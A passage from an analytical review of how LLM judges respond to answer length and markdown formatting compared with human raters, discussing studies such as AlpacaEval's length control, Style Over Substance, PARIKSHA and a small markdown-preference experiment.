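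The 21 correlations are also closer to zero than chance would normally produce. If length had no connection with the verdicts, a correlation from 2,391 independent pairs would still typically differ from zero by about 0.02, but all 21 are within about 0.01. Since the judges saw the same pairs, one lucky sample might explain this, but the calculation is worth checking.

The definition doesn't specify how a verdict becomes a number, how ties count, or whether the length difference changes sign when the answers swap places. If the sign stayed the same, results from the two orders would cancel out, and a judge that always chose the longer answer would score about zero. There is no evidence that this happened. The researchers have promised to release the individual verdicts, which would show whether it did.

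Even if the calculation is right, it can't establish that the bias has shrunk. The study includes no judge from 2023, and the earlier results it cites use other measures. A raw correlation near zero could also result from a penalty for length that offsets the better quality of longer answers. The study also suppressed the models' built-in reasoning where it could, and Soumik's results suggest that reasoning can change how a judge responds to length.

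### The same judges in different tests

All five of Soumik's judges also appear in *Reliability without Validity*, so we can compare results from different tests on roughly the same judges.

| Judge | Soumik, plain prompt | Length correlation on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
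| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two judges with no preference for length in Soumik's test have the highest correlations on MT-Bench, though the differences in the right-hand column are too small to mean anything. Model updates between the two studies could have changed some results, but they probably don't explain why every large score vanished. The contrast comes mainly from the tests, because Soumik's pairs make the judge choose between answers of similar quality or call a tie, whereas the MT-Bench pairs often have a clear winner.

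The differences within each study are better evidence about the judges themselves. Llama and Claude judged the same 50 pairs, and GPT-3.5 and the 2026 judges judged the same 500. The 2026 judges penalize padding, and this is a real change from GPT-3.5, at least under a prompt that warns against length bias. But Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not run on CALM's test, and the five 2026 judges were not run on Soumik's. A 2026 judge might reject redundant sentences and still prefer a fluent 178-word answer to an equally good 64-word one.

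## Do judges favour length and formatting more than people do?

Four of the five judges that Soumik tested chose markdown far more often than two human readers did, but a larger study found that people also strongly prefer structured answers. People and judges react similarly to longer answers that contain more information, but they differ more when the extra words add nothing.

### The same content with and without formatting

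Soumik used 50 questions on maths, coding, facts, creative writing and following instructions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content twice, once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. The judges saw every pair in both orders. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

To find out whether readers share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 of the pairs.

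| | Bias score, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | | 57% | 43% |

Soumik compares how often Llama and people chose markdown over prose, and concludes that Llama did so only 17 percentage points more often. This understates the difference, because Llama declared a tie in about a quarter of the pairs and chose prose only once. GPT-4o's verdicts were close to people's.

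The human figure is weak evidence about readers in general because it comes from only two people. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, barely more than chance. One of them also knew what the study was testing. Soumik excluded a third volunteer's answers because that person had picked "Response 1" every time. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points, which puts the upper limit at 70%, still well below the rates for the two Gemini models. But that margin covers chance variation in 60 choices, not differences between readers.

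The judges' preference for markdown also depends on the topic. On factual questions, every judge except GPT-4o scored between +0.70 and +1.00. On creative writing, those judges scored between 0 and +0.40, and GPT-4o favoured prose (−0.45). Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. The human results aren't split by topic, so they can't show whether people also like markdown more in maths than in stories.

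Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from +0.76 to +0.60 and Claude's from +0.68 to +0.49, but it raised Claude's and GPT-4o's scores for length. A prompt that combined reasoning with scoring criteria left Gemini at +0.74 and Claude at +0.73, so reasoning alone is at best a partial remedy.

### Other evidence on what readers prefer

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) took 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and had GPT-4o write one more structured answer and one less structured answer to each. Three online participants voted on each pair. Four reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often.

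If people really choose structured answers that often, most of the markdown preference in Soumik's test would match human taste. But the two studies used different questions and rewrites, and a "more structured" answer may also be better organised. It is also unclear how Bharadwaj and colleagues produced the less structured answers, because the prompt they published for this step is a copy of the one for removing flattery. In their training data, when only one of two answers was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, although those answers also differed in content.

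Votes on Chatbot Arena also suggest that style influences people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that style has a strong effect on the site's ranking of models, and that the ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for length and markdown. This kind of analysis can't fully separate style from quality, since better models may also format their answers more. The site, now called Arena, acknowledges the same limitation in a later analysis of emotional tone.

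Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so the scores may not hold for newer judges. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) gives some evidence that the problem persists. It presents the same scientific ideas in different styles and finds that style affects the judges' evaluations. But it uses research proposals instead of chat answers, so it can't show whether the markdown preference has grown or shrunk.

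### Longer answers and human votes

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared GPT-4 and Claude-1 as judges with crowd workers and experts. Each judged pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written to 40 general questions. The answers were about 100 or about 50 words long, and some contained deliberate errors. All four favoured longer text, GPT-4 most and the experts least.

They turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which an answer type gains points by winning. If types A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the wins, with a tie counting as half, is:

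1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| | Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | Several major errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 1091 | 970 | 1025 |
| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 892 |
| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 861 |
| Claude-1 | 1320 | 1052 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated the longer of the two correct versions 386 points higher, which gives it an expected score of 90% against the shorter one. The crowd workers' gap was 121 points, or 67%. But the crowd workers' ratings are close together for everything, partly because people declared more ties, so it is better to compare the effects of length and accuracy within each group. Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating 1.8 times as much as adding several major errors did. The ratio was about 0.5 for experts, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 0.8 for Claude-1. On this measure, length swayed the crowd workers most, and they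 were the only group to rate long answers with major errors above short correct ones.

The preference for 100-word answers isn't all bias, because a 50-word answer may leave out something useful. The judges were also prompted to consider the level of detail. The expert ratings are less certain than the others because they cover only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found that people favoured the longer answer slightly more than the LLM judge did. They compared 30 models in 10 Indian languages, using 21,690 pairs of natural answers of up to 300 words. Three native speakers voted on each pair, and GPT-4-32K judged the same pairs. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened for larger differences, perhaps because some very long answers were gibberish.

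Watts and colleagues measured how often the longer answer won, without controlling for quality, so their results may not contradict Saito and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 agreed with people less often when people preferred the shorter answer. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. People who are right 90% of the time would choose it in 66 pairs, and a judge that is right 80% of the time would choose it in 62. People would seem more biased towards length, although neither they nor the judge used length to choose.

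GPT-4 may well have been less accurate than people. It was worse at spotting grammatical mistakes in these languages, and when both answers contained made-up information, it still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. The small difference in *PARIKSHA* is therefore weak evidence that people have the stronger length bias. It does show that people can choose the longer answer more often than an LLM judge does and still judge well.

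### One model told to be brief or wordy

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of length effects in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They asked several models to answer AlpacaEval's 805 instructions three times: as usual, as concisely as possible while including all the necessary information, and with as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each answer with the one GPT-4 Turbo itself gave when prompted as usual. The table gives the win rates.

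| Model | Brief | Ordinary | Wordy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers score exactly 50% because they are the reference. Changing one sentence in the prompt moved its win rate by 41 points, and Claude 2.1 told to be wordy scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo told to be brief. Dubois and colleagues see this as a flaw, because a developer could raise a model's ranking without improving the model.

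A sound judge could also produce these numbers, because a brief answer may omit something the user wanted, even if the prompt asked for all the necessary information. It therefore matters whether people would react the same way. Hu and colleagues ran a close equivalent of the test with 25 human voters who worked in technology or research. They used similar instructions to get brief and detailed answers, and again compared them with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

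| Answers written by | People: brief → detailed | GPT-4 Turbo as judge: brief → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.8% → 61.6% | 16.0% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.7% → 46.1% | 11.1% → 50.8% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 9.2% → 45.5% | 13.2% → 42.7% |

Switching from brief to detailed answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 51 points among people and 50 points with the judge. For the other two models, people's votes moved at least as much as the judge's. These voters were not typical users, but the results suggest that the 41-point swing is not entirely a fault in the judge.

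A correction by Dubois and colleagues gives some evidence that judges favour length more than people do. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and then set the length term to zero. After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Arena's voters are themselves influenced by style, so the increase suggests that the judge rewarded length more than they did.

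The correction did much worse on Hu and colleagues' pairs. People gave GPT-4 Turbo's brief answers a win rate of 10.8%, while the judge's raw figure was 16.0% and the corrected figure was 35.2%. This is probably because the correction removes every effect of length, including the preference for longer answers that people share with the judge. That can help when some models have learned to write at length to score well, but it makes the win rate less accurate when the shorter answers contain less.

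### Do judges reward information instead of length?

To support their claim that length works mainly through information, Hu and colleagues split the quality Q of an answer z to an instruction x, as seen by a judge e, into two parts:

Q_e(z|x) ∝ D_e(z|x) + H_e(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers properties such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. H is information mass, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer remains unpredictable once the question is known. It usually grows with length. The answer with the higher Q wins the comparison.

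One set of experiments varied desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic answers lost to ordinary ones, and answers written to be more relevant or logical beat them. The other set varied the amount of detail, and the table above shows the results. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write answers of different lengths. The win rate rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708, then fell to 67% at 913.

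The drop at the end is evidence that the judge doesn't simply reward length, but it is less clear whether the drop supports the formula. Measured information was still rising at 913 words, so Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to lower desirability, but they have no separate measure of desirability to confirm this. The formula can fit either result for a longer answer, because a win can be attributed to its information and a loss to its desirability. The experiments on detail don't settle this either, because word count and information increased together.

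Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness, since a fact the reader needs and a fact the reader could do without may both raise it.

### When the extra words add nothing

If the information argument is right, a judge should give no credit for words that add no information. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave no extra credit when Hu and colleagues pasted an answer three times. But the much smaller Llama 3 8B preferred the repeated text, so the argument fails for at least some weak judges. It also fails for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which rewarded the repeated lists in Zheng and colleagues' test.

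Fluent padding is harder to explain with the information-mass argument. Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred Soumik's expanded answers, which were meant to add no new facts. Defending the argument by counting elaboration as information would excuse almost any padding that isn't a literal copy. The judges from 2026 that penalised redundant phrases fit the argument better. The argument doesn't cover the formatting results, because markdown and prose versions with the same content should have the same information mass.

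People reacted differently to fluent padding than to detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o make answers longer and change nothing else, using the double-rewrite method that Reber and colleagues proposed. People preferred the longer version in 33.7% of cases (30 of the 89 pairs with a clear majority), while reward models preferred it in 60.1% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges, and report that their verdicts differed most from human ones on length and vagueness.

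Judging by the published agreement rate, all three human voters agreed on only 14 of the 89 pairs, compared with 40 of 95 for structure. But a majority preferred the shorter version about twice as often as the longer one. Together with Hu and colleagues' results, this suggests that people like extra length when it adds detail and tend to dislike it otherwise, and that some LLM judges from 2024 and 2025 were worse at distinguishing the two cases.

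### Agreement with people, or quality itself

Measured by agreement with people, GPT-4 Turbo's penalty for brief answers in AlpacaEval was roughly right, and if anything too small. GPT-4o's treatment of markdown was also about right. The Gemini models favoured markdown too much if Soumik's two readers are typical, but perhaps not if Bharadwaj and colleagues' voters are.

The answer depends as much on which people the judge is compared with as on which judge is used. A judge trained to match Wu and Aji's crowd workers would learn to rate long answers with major errors above short correct ones, whereas one trained to match their experts would learn to prefer the short correct answers.

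If the standard is the quality of the answers, a preference can be wrong even when everyone shares it. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, meaning how well a model behaves as intended. By this standard, the human votes on brief and detailed answers can't show that the AlpacaEval judge is unbiased. That would require checking whether the brief answers left out anything the user needed.

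The same applies to formatting. A list is useful if it helps readers find a step or notice a warning, but not if it only looks thorough. Votes on which version people prefer can't separate these cases. Testing how quickly and accurately readers can use each version would separate them better, and the results could justify markdown for instructions but not for a short story.
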